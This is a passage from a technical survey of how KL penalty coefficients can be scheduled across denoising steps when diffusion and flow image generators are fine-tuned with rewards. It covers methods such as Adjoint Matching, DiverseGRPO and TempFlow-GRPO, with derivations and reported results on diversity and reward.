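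Geo-FSRL's lead was larger for video. With Geo-FSRL, a four-step version of Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 9.24 on one HPSv3 measure and 2.07 on motion quality, compared with 8.15 and 1.26 with Flow-CPS. But all of these scores come from the reward models used in training. In the only outside check, five people compared 20 pairs of images and preferred Geo-FSRL to Flow-CPS 58% of the time. The margin and sample were too small to show that the higher rewards meant better pictures.

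## Schedules across denoising steps derived from control theory

Flow-GRPO's unequal step weights are a by-product of its sampler. With control theory, one can choose the weights deliberately and calculate what a perfectly trained model would then generate. In this framework, the fine-tuned model follows the reference model's denoising process but adds a push at each moment. The KL divergence depends on the size of the pushes, so penalizing them more at some times than at others amounts to a schedule of penalty coefficients.

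### Steering a denoising process

Here time t runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished image, which is the reverse of Flow-GRPO's numbering. The steered process is

$$dX_t=\big[b(X_t,t)+\sigma(t)\,u(X_t,t)\big]dt+\sigma(t)\,dB_t$$

where b is the direction in which the reference model moves the image, σ(t) is the noise level, B is a continuous random walk and u is the push. Over a short time Δt, the push moves the average next image by σuΔt, while the sampler adds noise with standard deviation σ√Δt. The Gaussian formula for one denoising step then gives a divergence of ½‖u‖²Δt. Girsanov's theorem makes this exact in continuous time. For a given starting noise, the path KL equals half the squared push, added up over time and averaged over the steered paths:

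$$\text{path KL}=\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt$$

Concentrating the same total push into a shorter time uses more KL divergence. A constant push of 1 over the whole process uses 0.5 nats, while a push of 2 for half the time uses 1 nat.

When the KL coefficient β is the same at every denoising step, the optimal control is σ(t)/β times the gradient of the soft value. It moves the image in the direction that increases the soft value fastest and, for a given gradient, is larger at steps with more noise.

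### The bias from the starting noise

Fine-tuning usually leaves the distribution of starting noise alone, which keeps a uniform coefficient from producing the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, give the distribution it produces instead. In terms of the soft value V₀ of the starting noise x₀, it is

$$p^{*}(x_0,x_1)=p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0,x_1)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-V_0(x_0)}{\beta}\right)$$

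The V₀ term cancels the advantage of a promising starting noise. The tilted distribution would make such a noise more common, but the fine-tuned model has to draw it as often as before.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the starting noise and the finished value each follow a standard normal distribution under the reference, with correlation ρ between them, and the reward is the finished value itself. The tilted distribution has an average of 1/β, but with the starting noise fixed, the best model's average is (1 − ρ²)/β. Fine-tuning therefore achieves 36% of the intended shift when ρ is 0.8 and none of it when ρ is 1, as when the sampler adds no noise.

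*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* removes the bias by learning a new distribution of starting noise. The method, ELEGANT, first runs the reference model many times and trains a network to predict the reward from the starting noise. It then uses a KL penalty to train a second diffusion process that generates starting noise with high predicted reward, and fine-tunes the original model to generate from that noise.

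The simplified prediction step is approximate because the soft value depends on the whole spread of rewards that can follow a starting noise, but the network predicts only their average. The two differ by a constant if the spread is the same for every starting noise. Otherwise, the method undervalues noises that lead to highly variable rewards.

One experiment tested over-optimization on eight-letter DNA sequences. The true reward measured how strongly a sequence binds to certain human proteins, and the proxy was a network trained to predict that reward.

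| Training | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| No KL penalty, updating only the last fifth of the process | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, confining the updates to late steps barely helped. ELEGANT did best, but it also uses the reward's gradient, while PPO uses only the reward's value. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of learning the starting noise.

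ELEGANT's solution was also some way from the theoretical optimum. In another run on this task, its path KL was 82 nats. Only 65,536 sequences are possible, so if the reference generated them all equally often, the outcome KL could not exceed 11.1 nats. At the exact optimum, the path KL equals the outcome KL, so most of the 82 nats probably came from changes that didn't affect the final sequence.

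*Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the theory behind ELEGANT more rigorously and extends the analysis from KL to f-divergences, a broad family of measures that includes KL.

### Adding enough noise to forget the start

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues avoid the second diffusion process by changing the sampler's noise. If the finished image is independent of the starting noise, the V₀ term has no effect on the distribution of images, and a uniform coefficient gives exactly the tilted distribution. They call such a process memoryless. For the straight path between noise and image that flow models commonly use, their schedule is

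$$\sigma(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2(1-t)}{t}}$$

The noise is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. This schedule is Flow-GRPO's with a noise level of √2, about twice the 0.7 that Flow-GRPO uses.

The difference between noise levels of 0.7 and √2 matters in practice. Without added noise, 56% of the noisy image at t = 0.1 carries over directly to t = 0.5, not counting its influence on the network's guess at the finished image. That share falls to 32% at a noise level of 0.7 and to 6% with the memoryless schedule (√2). In continuous time, any Flow-GRPO noise level above zero would erase the starting noise, because the added noise is infinite at t = 0. Real samplers take a limited number of steps and avoid that point, so at 0.7 they probably keep some of the bias.

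Another reason to use the memoryless schedule is that developers usually switch to a noiseless sampler after fine-tuning. Such a sampler relies on a fixed relationship between the network's velocity and the distribution of noisy images at each time. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the memoryless schedule preserves this relationship during fine-tuning. In their one-dimensional test, training with the memoryless schedule gave the correct distribution, while constant noise gave a biased one.

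Their training method, also called Adjoint Matching, needs a reward that can be differentiated. It works as follows:

1. Generate images from the current model with memoryless noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward at each finished image, and carry it backwards through the reference model's denoising steps. The result, g_t, estimates how a small change to the image at time t would have changed the reward.
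3. Adjust the network so that its push at each time is closer to σ(t)g_t/β.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\int_0^1\Big\|u(X_t,t)-\frac{\sigma(t)\,g_t}{\beta}\Big\|^2dt\right]$$

An exact gradient would also account for how a change at time t alters later pushes and the KL penalty on them. Adjoint Matching leaves those terms out because they average to zero at the optimum, so each update takes less compute. The best push is still the only one at which the gradient of the loss is zero.

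### How large each coefficient must be

A schedule is useful only if the resulting problem has a well-defined solution. In *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) proved that it does under certain conditions, using a separate coefficient β_t for each of a finite number of denoising steps. Their objective is the one the step-by-step recursion solves, except that fine-tuning can change only the mean of each step.

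Their condition is

$$\beta_t\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_t^2\,L_{t+1}}{1-\lambda_t},\qquad 0<\lambda_t<1$$

Here σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise at step t, and L_{t+1} limits how quickly the gradient of the next step's value can change. As the push gets larger, the reward may grow at an increasing rate, while the penalty grows with the square of the push. The condition ensures that the penalty eventually outgrows the reward, so each noisy image has a single best push. Han and colleagues also assume that the reward and the reference model are smooth. The best push then varies smoothly with the noisy image, which makes it easier for a network to learn.

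If L is 5 and the noise is 0.1, the coefficient must exceed 0.05. Doubling the noise raises this minimum to 0.2. The bound L also grows with every step back from the finished image. If each step multiplied it by 1.2, fifty steps would multiply it by about 9,100. The guarantee can therefore require much larger coefficients at early steps, for reasons unrelated to variety or reward hacking. But it is a worst-case guarantee, and a problem that violates the condition may still have a single good solution.

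Larger coefficients also make Han and colleagues' algorithm converge faster. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and updates its estimate of the best push several times at each step. Apart from errors passed back from later steps, each update multiplies the error by at most 1 − λ_t. A coefficient of twice σ_t²L_{t+1} allows a λ_t of 0.5, so each update at least halves the error.

Although the coefficient could vary between steps, Han and colleagues used 0.01 at every step when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5. For the prompt "Four wolves in the park", they also tried 0.1 and 1.0. The lowest value gave the highest proxy reward and the most pictures with about four wolves, but also the largest divergence. Bounding L for a real image generator and reward model is difficult, so it is unclear whether any of these values met the condition.

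### When tilting changes the wrong thing

Even a method that reaches the tilted distribution exactly may change features that the developer wanted to keep. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) illustrates this with points in a plane. The reference distribution puts half the points in a cluster around (−2, 0) with variance s₁ = 0.25, and half in a cluster around (2, 0) with variance s₂ = 0.5. The reward is minus half the squared distance from the horizontal axis. Both clusters are centred on that axis, so a model could increase the reward by flattening each cluster towards it, without moving any points from one cluster to the other.

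The tilted distribution flattens the clusters but also moves points between them. Beyler and Bach write a for 1/β. The ratio of points in the tight cluster to points in the wide one becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+a\,s_2}{1+a\,s_1}}$$

At a = 10, the ratio is 1.31, a split of about 57 to 43. The distance between the clusters does not appear in the formula because KL divergence does not depend on how far apart two outputs are.

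This shift adds almost no reward. At a = 10, tilting raises the average reward from −0.1875 to −0.0383, while flattening the clusters by the same amount and keeping the split even would raise it to −0.0387. The tilted distribution puts more weight on the tight cluster mainly because flattening it takes 0.27 nats of KL, compared with 0.48 for the wide one. This difference in KL accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the clusters' soft values.

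Beyler and Bach considered replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared distance that each output moves. That would roughly preserve the balance between the clusters, but it could produce unnatural images. For example, if the reward is the brightness of a handwritten digit, turning the black background grey achieves a given increase in reward with the smallest squared distance. Their solution keeps the KL penalty and makes it stronger while the model is still choosing between clusters.

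### Critical windows

That solution requires knowing when the model makes the choice. Work on critical windows defines a feature as settled at a given time if almost every path through the current noisy image leads to a finished image with that feature. The feature's window is the period in which the outcome goes from open to nearly certain. Beyler and Bach cite a 2024 analysis by Marvin Li and Sitan Chen, who derived bounds on when the window opens and closes. Both bounds depend on the feature's spatial scale. In data with features at several scales, the large ones settle first.

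The two clusters show why. With memoryless noise, the noisy point at time t has the same distribution as t times a finished point plus (1 − t) times fresh noise. At t = 0.25, the cluster centres are 1 unit apart and the spread around each is about 0.77, so someone who saw only the noisy point could predict its final cluster correctly about 74% of the time. At t = 0.5, the centres are 2 units apart and the spread is about 0.6, so the prediction would be right 96% of the time. If the clusters were farther apart, the prediction would reach the same accuracy earlier.

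The window in which a feature is determined depends on the sampler as well as the data. If the sampler adds no noise during denoising, the starting noise determines the finished image, so every feature is already fixed at t = 0. A penalty on early steps can protect a coarse feature only if that feature is still undetermined during those steps.

### Weighting the cost of the push

Beyler and Bach multiply the cost of the push by a weight w(t):

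$$\max_u\;\mathbb{E}\left[a\,r(X_1)-\int_0^1\frac{w(t)}{2}\|u(X_t,t)\|^2dt\right]$$

Dividing by a gives a penalty coefficient of w(t)/a at time t. Multiplying w and a by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so w(1) is set to 1. The coefficient at the end is then 1/a, and w(t) is the ratio of the coefficient at time t to that final value.

They prove that the weighted cost penalises the KL divergence of every initial part of the process. Let K_t be the path KL from the start up to time t. By Girsanov's theorem, K_t grows at a rate of ½‖u‖² on average. Integration by parts then gives

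$$\int_0^1 w(t)\,dK_t=w(1)\,K_1-\int_0^1K_t\,dw(t)$$

Whenever the weight falls, dw is negative and the last term adds a penalty on all the divergence accumulated up to that time. Suppose the weight is 5 until a switch time and 1 afterwards, and the divergence is 2 nats before the switch and 3 nats after it. Weighting each period separately gives 5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 13. Applying a weight of 1 to all 5 nats and an extra weight of 4 to the 2 nats before the switch gives the same total, 5 + 4 × 2 = 13.

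Limiting the early path KL limits how much the model can change the mix of half-finished images. If the path KL before the switch is 0.005 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the share of half-finished images the reference model would turn into any given class changes by at most five percentage points. A second version of the proof covers weights that rise over time. Each rise adds a penalty on the steps that follow, so these weights protect details and leave the composition freer to change.

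Training needs only one change to the Adjoint Matching loss, a division by w(t):

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\int_0^1\Big\|u(X_t,t)-\frac{a\,\sigma(t)\,g_t}{w(t)}\Big\|^2dt\right]$$

The backward calculation of g_t stays the same, so the weight adds no computation. Where w(t) is very large, the target push is almost zero and training holds the model to the reference. Leaving early steps out of the loss would not have this effect, because the same network handles every step and training it on late steps can change what it does at early ones.

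Beyler and Bach also multiply the whole squared error at time t by 2t(1 − t), which prevents numerical problems near t = 0 and t = 1. This second weight changes how much errors at each time count in training, but it does not change the best push. They prove that the best push is the only one at which the loss has zero gradient. But the proof assumes the push can vary freely, and a network with finitely many parameters could get stuck at a different push.

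### Results for different switch times

In the two-cluster example, ordinary Adjoint Matching followed the theoretical curve for the tilted distribution, and the clusters became less balanced as the reward rose. At high rewards, they were even less balanced than predicted. Beyler and Bach then set the weight to 100,000 before a switch time and 1 after it. With the switch at 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, the reward rose and the balance between the clusters stayed the same. With the switch at 0.25, the results were close to those of ordinary Adjoint Matching, as expected if the choice of cluster has not yet been made at that time. Decreasing the weight exponentially also worked well, but decreasing it linearly helped less.

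These comparisons fix the average reward and let the KL divergence vary. The weighted models must have used more path KL than a uniform coefficient needs to reach the same reward, but in return they gained balance between the clusters.

Another experiment used four clusters, at the corners of a rectangle 8 units wide and 4 high, with a reward that increased towards the upper right. Ordinary Adjoint Matching soon moved everything into the upper-right cluster. A switch at 0.5 only delayed this. A switch at 0.6 kept the balance between left and right, but each side collapsed into its upper cluster. Switches at 0.7 and 0.8 preserved all four clusters.

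A short calculation accounts for this pattern. Take a typical point on course for one cluster when the penalty drops at time t. Under the reference, it has a small chance of ending in another cluster at distance d. Tilting multiplies that chance by the exponential of a times the difference in reward. For these clusters, crossing becomes more likely than staying once

$$a>\frac{d\,t^2}{2(1-t)^2}$$

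| Switch time | a needed to cross from left to right (d = 8) | a needed to cross from bottom to top (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 32 |

Beyler and Bach varied a from 0.2 to 9.2. This range covers both crossings at 0.5, essentially only the vertical one at 0.6, and neither at 0.7 or 0.8. A strong enough reward combined with a weak enough later penalty can therefore unsettle a feature that is settled under the reference, and a stronger reward requires a later switch.

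The test closest to real images used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The reward was average brightness, and the model was free to generate any digit. Zeros contain much more white than ones, so the easiest way to raise the average is to draw more zeros. A separate classifier counted how often each digit appeared in 50,000 samples from each model. The table compares models with similar brightness.

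| Training | Brightness | Coefficient after the switch | Zeros | Ones | Eights | Rarest digit relative to the most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | – | 10.2% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 0.83 |
| Uniform weight | 0.176 | 0.100 | 18.0% | 3.4% | 13.1% | 0.19 |
| Switch at 0.25 | 0.181 | 0.027 | 12.0% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 0.20 |
| Switch at 0.35 | 0.180 | 0.011 | 10.6% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 0.54 |
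| Switch at 0.45 | 0.180 | 0.004 | 10.5% | 9.1% | 12.4% | 0.64 |

With the switch at 0.45, the shares of zeros and ones stayed close to the original model's, but eights still became more common. When the reward was for darkness instead, ordinary Adjoint Matching doubled the share of ones to 19.6%, while switching at 0.45 kept it at 10.3%.

A badly timed switch can make one imbalance worse as it corrects another. With the switch at 0.25, the model generated far fewer extra zeros than under a uniform weight but more extra eights. It seems that by then it was mostly fixed which images would be zeros, but other digits could still become eights.

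Later switches also left less time to brighten the image, so they needed a weaker penalty to reach the same brightness. With the switch at 0.45, the coefficient after it was about 23 times lower than the uniform one. This could be a serious drawback with a learned reward model, because so weak a penalty would do little to stop the generator from adding late details that the reward model scores too highly. The MNIST experiment can't show whether that happens, since its reward is the actual brightness and its main measure of success is the balance between digits.

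### What the theory leaves open

Given a weight w(t), the theory defines the best push and provides a loss for learning it, but it does not determine the weight itself. Beyler and Bach chose the exponential, straight-line and step shapes by hand, and compared switch times by training a model for each and counting the results. With Gaussian clusters, a developer could calculate a suitable switch time from the distances and variances. For photographs, nobody knows these distances, and the developer would first have to decide which features to preserve and find a way to count them.

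A developer could instead set a limit on the path KL before the switch and raise the early coefficient until the model stays within the limit. Pinsker's inequality would convert this limit into a bound on how much the distribution of half-finished images can change. The limit is easier to interpret than a coefficient, but choosing it and the switch time would still require judgement.

Unequal weights also remove one advantage of the memoryless schedule. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' guarantee for noiseless sampling relies on the fine-tuned model keeping the reference's distribution over noisy images for each finished image. With unequal weights, the optimum favours some intermediate images over others, so this condition generally fails. Sampling without noise after weighted training could therefore change the balance that the schedule was designed to protect. Beyler and Bach's proofs don't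 rule this out because they cover only the noisy process.

Their experiments also used only small models that generate images without a text prompt. DiverseGRPO likewise penalises early steps more heavily. It uses only reward scores and comes with no formula for the distribution it produces.

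## Schedules across denoising steps chosen by experiment

Control theory predicts what a schedule will do, but the developer still has to choose one. Most published schedules for image models come from experiments. A team measures which denoising steps matter most, changes how the model is trained on them, and compares the results. Some teams have used this approach to hold the early steps closer to the reference model, and others to train them harder.

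### Measuring what each step decides

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much different denoising steps affect the diversity of a generator's images. They generated groups of images that shared their first steps and then separated, and compared the images with DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar two images look to people. Groups that shared more steps had more similar images. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity, so an average early step affected diversity about four times as much as an average later one.

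In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured each step's effect on reward instead of appearance. They made the sampler random at one step and deterministic at all the others to trace differences in the final score to that step. Across 200 prompts with 24 images each, the spread of PickScore rewards peaked in the first three steps and was close to zero in the seventh to ninth. Part of this pattern comes from the sampler, which adds more noise early, so a different noise schedule could move the peak.

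A third test examined which denoising steps fine-tuning had changed. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) started images with a fine-tuned face generator and switched to the original model partway through. Switching made little difference to the image once the fine-tuned model had run at least 20 of the 40 steps. The test used only 15 trajectories, but its result agrees with those of the other two tests.

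The importance of early denoising steps can justify opposite schedules. Most of the variety arises in those steps, so a stronger KL penalty there should preserve it. But they also determine most of the reward, so training them harder should raise the reward faster.

### A penalty on the first four steps

DiverseGRPO restrains the early steps. Because the usual KL penalty is weakest at the noisy early steps, Liu and colleagues removed its division by the noise variance and penalised only the first K steps:

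$$\mathcal{L}_t=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 & \text{for the first } K \text{ steps}\\ 0 & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

They call this a Wasserstein penalty. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another, and for two Gaussians with the same noise it is the distance between their means. They set K to 4, which covers four of the ten training steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and four of the six for FLUX.1-dev.

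Let t run from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. With Flow-GRPO's sampler, changing the velocity by Δv moves the mean by (1 + a²/2)ΔtΔv, so the new penalty is

$$\tfrac12\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\right)^2\Delta t^2\,\|\Delta v\|^2$$

The weight now depends only on the step size, not on the time t. If the steps are equally long, a given change in velocity adds the same amount to the penalty at each of the first four steps. With the ordinary KL penalty, the same change would add almost four times as much at t = 0.7 as at t = 0.9. If one step is 1.6 times as long as another, it gets about 2.6 times the weight.

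Measured in nats, this schedule falls. The undivided difference equals the KL divergence times the noise variance, so the coefficient per nat is proportional to t/(1 − t). This coefficient is 3.9 times as high at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.7, and it drops to zero after the fourth step.

Removing the late penalty can itself protect variety. In the earlier two-step example, the reference model earned the reward half the time with kind A and a tenth of the time with kind B. If the second step has no penalty, the best model earns the reward every time with either kind. Kind A then has no advantage, so the first step still chooses it 50% of the time. But the second step's KL rises to 1.50 nats, compared with 0.45 nats for both steps together under the uniform coefficient. Real late steps can't earn the reward from every composition, so some pressure on the early steps would remain.

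The table compares DiverseGRPO with Flow-GRPO. Diversity is measured with DreamSim. Distance from the original model is measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares image features and is lower when two sets of images are more similar.

| Model and training reward | Diversity, Flow-GRPO | Diversity, DiverseGRPO | Distance, Flow-GRPO | Distance, DiverseGRPO | PickScore, Flow-GRPO | PickScore, DiverseGRPO |
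|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 56.2 | 43.1 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 68.7 | 62.5 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 34.0 | 29.8 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

Diversity was 14 to 19% higher than with Flow-GRPO at nearly the same quality, but the Flow-GRPO runs had no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues left it out because it slowed the improvement in quality too much for a direct comparison. This made Flow-GRPO the baseline most likely to collapse, because by their own analysis, training without a penalty increases the share of any kind of image whose average reward is above the overall average, until only the best-scoring kind is left.

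DiverseGRPO also gives a bonus for unusual images. It sorts the images for each prompt into clusters of similar ones and adds 0.7√(N/n) to each image's reward, where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the size of the image's cluster. With 16 images, one in a cluster of four gets a bonus of 1.40 and one in a cluster of twelve gets 0.81. That difference is large compared with the average PickScore of 0.88, so the bonus may explain much of the result.

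In an ablation, the penalty schedule alone increased diversity, and adding the bonus increased it significantly further. The 14 to 19% gains therefore overstate the effect of the schedule alone. Penalising more steps also increased diversity, but the extra gains were limited, which suggests that the first few steps account for most of the increase. The ablation did not include a uniform KL penalty or an equally strong penalty on late steps, so it supports an early penalty over none, but can't show that an early penalty is better than one spread over the whole process.

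### Starting the training partway through

Barceló and colleagues tried to protect the early steps by leaving them out of training. Their method, Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF), generates a reference image, adds noise to return it to an intermediate step, and denoises it several times from there. It then scores the resulting images and trains only on the steps from that point on. Because the images all start from the same partly noised picture, they share the composition that survived the noise and differ mostly in finer features.

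The starting point moves between phases of training. One version used windows at steps 8–12, 18–22 and 28–32 of 40, so the loss never included the first eight steps. A variant called HRF-D chooses the starting point automatically by favouring steps that raise the reward without moving the images far from the reference images.

The baseline was DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for image generators. All the models started from the same face generator. The aesthetic reward came from a learned model, while the other two rewards favoured images that compress to small and large files, respectively. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of image a sample contains.

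| Task | Measure | Original | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | Score (higher is better) | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| Aesthetic quality | Vendi score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| Small files | File size (lower is better) | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
| Small files | Vendi score | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |
| Large files | File size (higher is better) | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
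| Large files | Vendi score | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |

On aesthetic quality, HRF achieved only 16% of DDPO's improvement, although Barceló and colleagues describe the rewards as comparable. Stopping DDPO at the same score might have preserved as much variety. HRF-D is more convincing, because it achieved 68% of DDPO's improvement with 13% of DDPO's loss of variety. But its learning rate on that task was 30 times DDPO's, so the starting point wasn't the only difference. HRF-D did better than DDPO on both reward and variety for large files, but had little advantage on either for small files.

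The best windows also depended on the reward. Later windows suited aesthetic quality, while earlier ones suited both file-size tasks. A schedule tuned for one reward may therefore work poorly for another.

### One network for every step

Leaving a step out of the loss doesn't hold it fixed, because the steps share most of the network's weights. Suppose training at a late step tries to move the network's output in direction g. With a small learning rate η, the output at an early step also changes, by approximately

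$$\Delta v_{\mathrm{early}}\approx\eta\,J_{\mathrm{early}}\,J_{\mathrm{late}}^{\top}\,g$$

Each J is a matrix of derivatives showing how that step's output responds to each weight. The change is zero only if the weight update that helps the late step happens to have no effect on the early output. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, trains a small set of added weights but normally uses the same ones at every step.

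In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with DRaFT-1, which backpropagates the reward's gradient through only the last of 25 denoising steps. That step can hardly change a pose or a background. Yet after training on PickScore, the larger model, SDXL, drew an astronaut on a unicorn with almost no variation in pose or background. Using the original model for the early part of generation restored the variety. Training at the last step must therefore have changed what the network did at earlier steps.

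A penalty at early steps counteracts this effect. If training at a late step moves the early output away from the reference, the penalty's gradient pulls it back. But that gradient acts on the same shared weights, so it can also limit how much the late steps change. DiverseGRPO's last six steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 may therefore be partly constrained, even though they have no penalty of their own.

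### Blending in the reference model during generation

Jena and colleagues turned the use of the original model at early steps into a method called annealed importance guidance. It leaves training alone and blends the two networks' outputs whenever someone generates an image. If s is the fraction of the process already completed, the output is

$$f(x)=(1-s^{p})\,f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+s^{p}\,f_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x)$$

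The process starts with the reference model and ends with the fine-tuned one. A larger p delays the shift from one to the other. Halfway through, the fine-tuned model's share is 50% for p = 1, 25% for p = 2 and about 3% for p = 5.

Blending sets the KL divergence at each step more directly than a penalty coefficient does. With a sampler that adds the same noise for both models, blending moves the mean a fraction s^p of the way from the reference to the tuned model. The divergence is proportional to the square of that distance. Halfway through, where s = 1/2, a step with p = 2 therefore has one sixteenth of the divergence that the tuned model would have from the same noisy image.

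Jena and colleagues compared this blending method with KL penalties at eight strengths and with LoRA scaling, which shrinks the trained weight changes by the same factor at every step. Blending gave the best trade-off between reward and variety for models trained on PickScore, but its advantage was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the blended images to those from the unrestrained tuned model for both variety and quality.

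Jena and colleagues wrote the KL penalty as a sum over all the steps, but they computed its gradient only through the last few, as DRaFT does for the reward, and only through the last step with DRaFT-1. The penalty therefore did not directly constrain the early steps, where the loss of variety arose, so the comparison with KL did not test restraining the early steps against restraining all steps equally.

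Blending is still convenient because a user can change p without retraining, whereas each KL coefficient required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours. But blending needs the outputs of both networks at most steps, which can nearly double the computation needed to generate an image.

The method also relies on the reference model's composition being good enough to keep. Jena and colleagues assume that every kind of image the reference produces has a high-reward version nearby. This is usually true when raising the reward means changing the style, but less often when it means changing the number, position or attributes of objects. Their images looked better but did not follow the prompts much more closely.

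### Training the early steps harder

He and colleagues started from the opposite complaint, that ordinary training neglects the early steps. With Flow-GRPO's sampler, the factor by which a step's reward gradient acts on the velocity is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}$$

For steps of equal length, this factor is nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Most of the training effort therefore goes into late steps, where choices hardly affect the reward. TempFlow-GRPO multiplies the reward part of the loss by the noise level at each step, σ_t√Δt, scaled to average 1. The product of the two factors is proportional to Δt, so equally long steps get equal weight. The KL coefficient is the same at every step.

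The method also uses branching. It makes the sampler random at one step at a time and compares images that share everything before that step, so each step gets its own reward signal. On GenEval, the full method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score from 0.63 to 0.97 in 3,800 training steps. Flow-GRPO reached 0.88 in the same number of steps and needed 5,600 to reach 0.95. In the ablation, the noise weights raised the score at 1,200 steps from 0.82 to 0.92, a larger gain than branching or grouping images by their starting noise gave.

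Multiplying the reward signal at a step acts like dividing that step's KL coefficient, so the noise weights also change the balance between reward and penalty. The table gives the effective KL coefficient per nat under three rules, relative to its value at t = 0.5.

| Rule | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO's KL penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same penalty, with the reward weighted by noise | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
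| Squared difference without the variance, at every step | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |

DiverseGRPO applies the last rule only to its first four denoising steps. Its penalty tightens the constraint on the early steps, whereas noise weighting loosens it relative to the late steps.

With branching, the target probably moves less than the table implies. When the images in a group differ only because of one late step, their rewards are almost the same. GRPO divides by the spread of those rewards, which inflates the tiny differences until they count as much as the large ones from an early step. He and colleagues found that the spread closely followed the noise level, so multiplying by the noise level largely undoes the inflation. The full method may therefore be close to an ordinary reward with one coefficient.

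TempFlow-GRPO also showed a lower KL divergence than Flow-GRPO throughout training. The TempFlow-GRPO paper interprets this as better preservation of the original model. But a given change in velocity adds much less divergence at early steps, so moving training effort there can lower the measured KL even if the pictures change just as much. The paper's tests tracked reward and KL but not variety, so they don't show whether the compositions became more alike.

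*E-GRPO* (2026) concentrates training on noisy steps even more strongly, and reports that a model can learn effectively from high-entropy steps alone. The entropy of a Gaussian step depends only on how much noise the sampler adds, so the high-entropy steps under Flow-GRPO's schedule are mostly early ones. E-GRPO merges several low-entropy steps into a single random step with high entropy.

A similar idea works for training on preference pairs. In Diffusion-DPO, the preference signal is weak at early steps. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* compensates in two ways. Training draws early steps more often, with each step 0.9 times as likely as the one before it. It also multiplies the signal by

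$$\lambda(t)=1+\alpha\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}}\right)$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, norm rescales the values over time and α is 1 or 2. The multiplier is largest at the noisiest steps and falls as the image becomes clearer.

As a third change, unrelated to the schedule, the method periodically replaces the reference model with the current one until the reference has moved a set distance from the original. The table shows how often images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the original model's, averaged over five automatic judges.

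| Moving reference | Early steps drawn more often | Larger early multiplier | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 69.38% |
| No | Yes | No | 67.82% |
| Yes | No | No | 76.84% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76.95% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 78.83% |

Most of the improvement came from the moving reference, which loosens the restraint at every step. Drawing early steps more often lowered the win rate when used alone and made almost no difference with a moving reference. The multiplier added about two points. These results only weakly support the schedule. Like TempFlow-GRPO's tests, these comparisons didn't measure variety.

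The multiplier λ has two opposite effects at each denoising step. At the start of training, a larger λ increases the gradient, so the model learns faster at that step. But λ also acts as the step's penalty coefficient, so a larger value eventually keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller departure is enough to satisfy the same preference. The paper notes this connection and keeps λ from falling too low at late steps, where too little restraint could ruin the images. The runs lasted only 1,000 updates at a very low learning rate, so the effect on speed probably mattered more.

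### Combining restraint with faster learning

How fast a model learns at a step and how far it should eventually move there are separate choices. A developer can control both by multiplying the whole objective at a step by a weight w_t, including the penalty:

$$w_t\,\big(\text{reward signal}-\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}_t\big)$$

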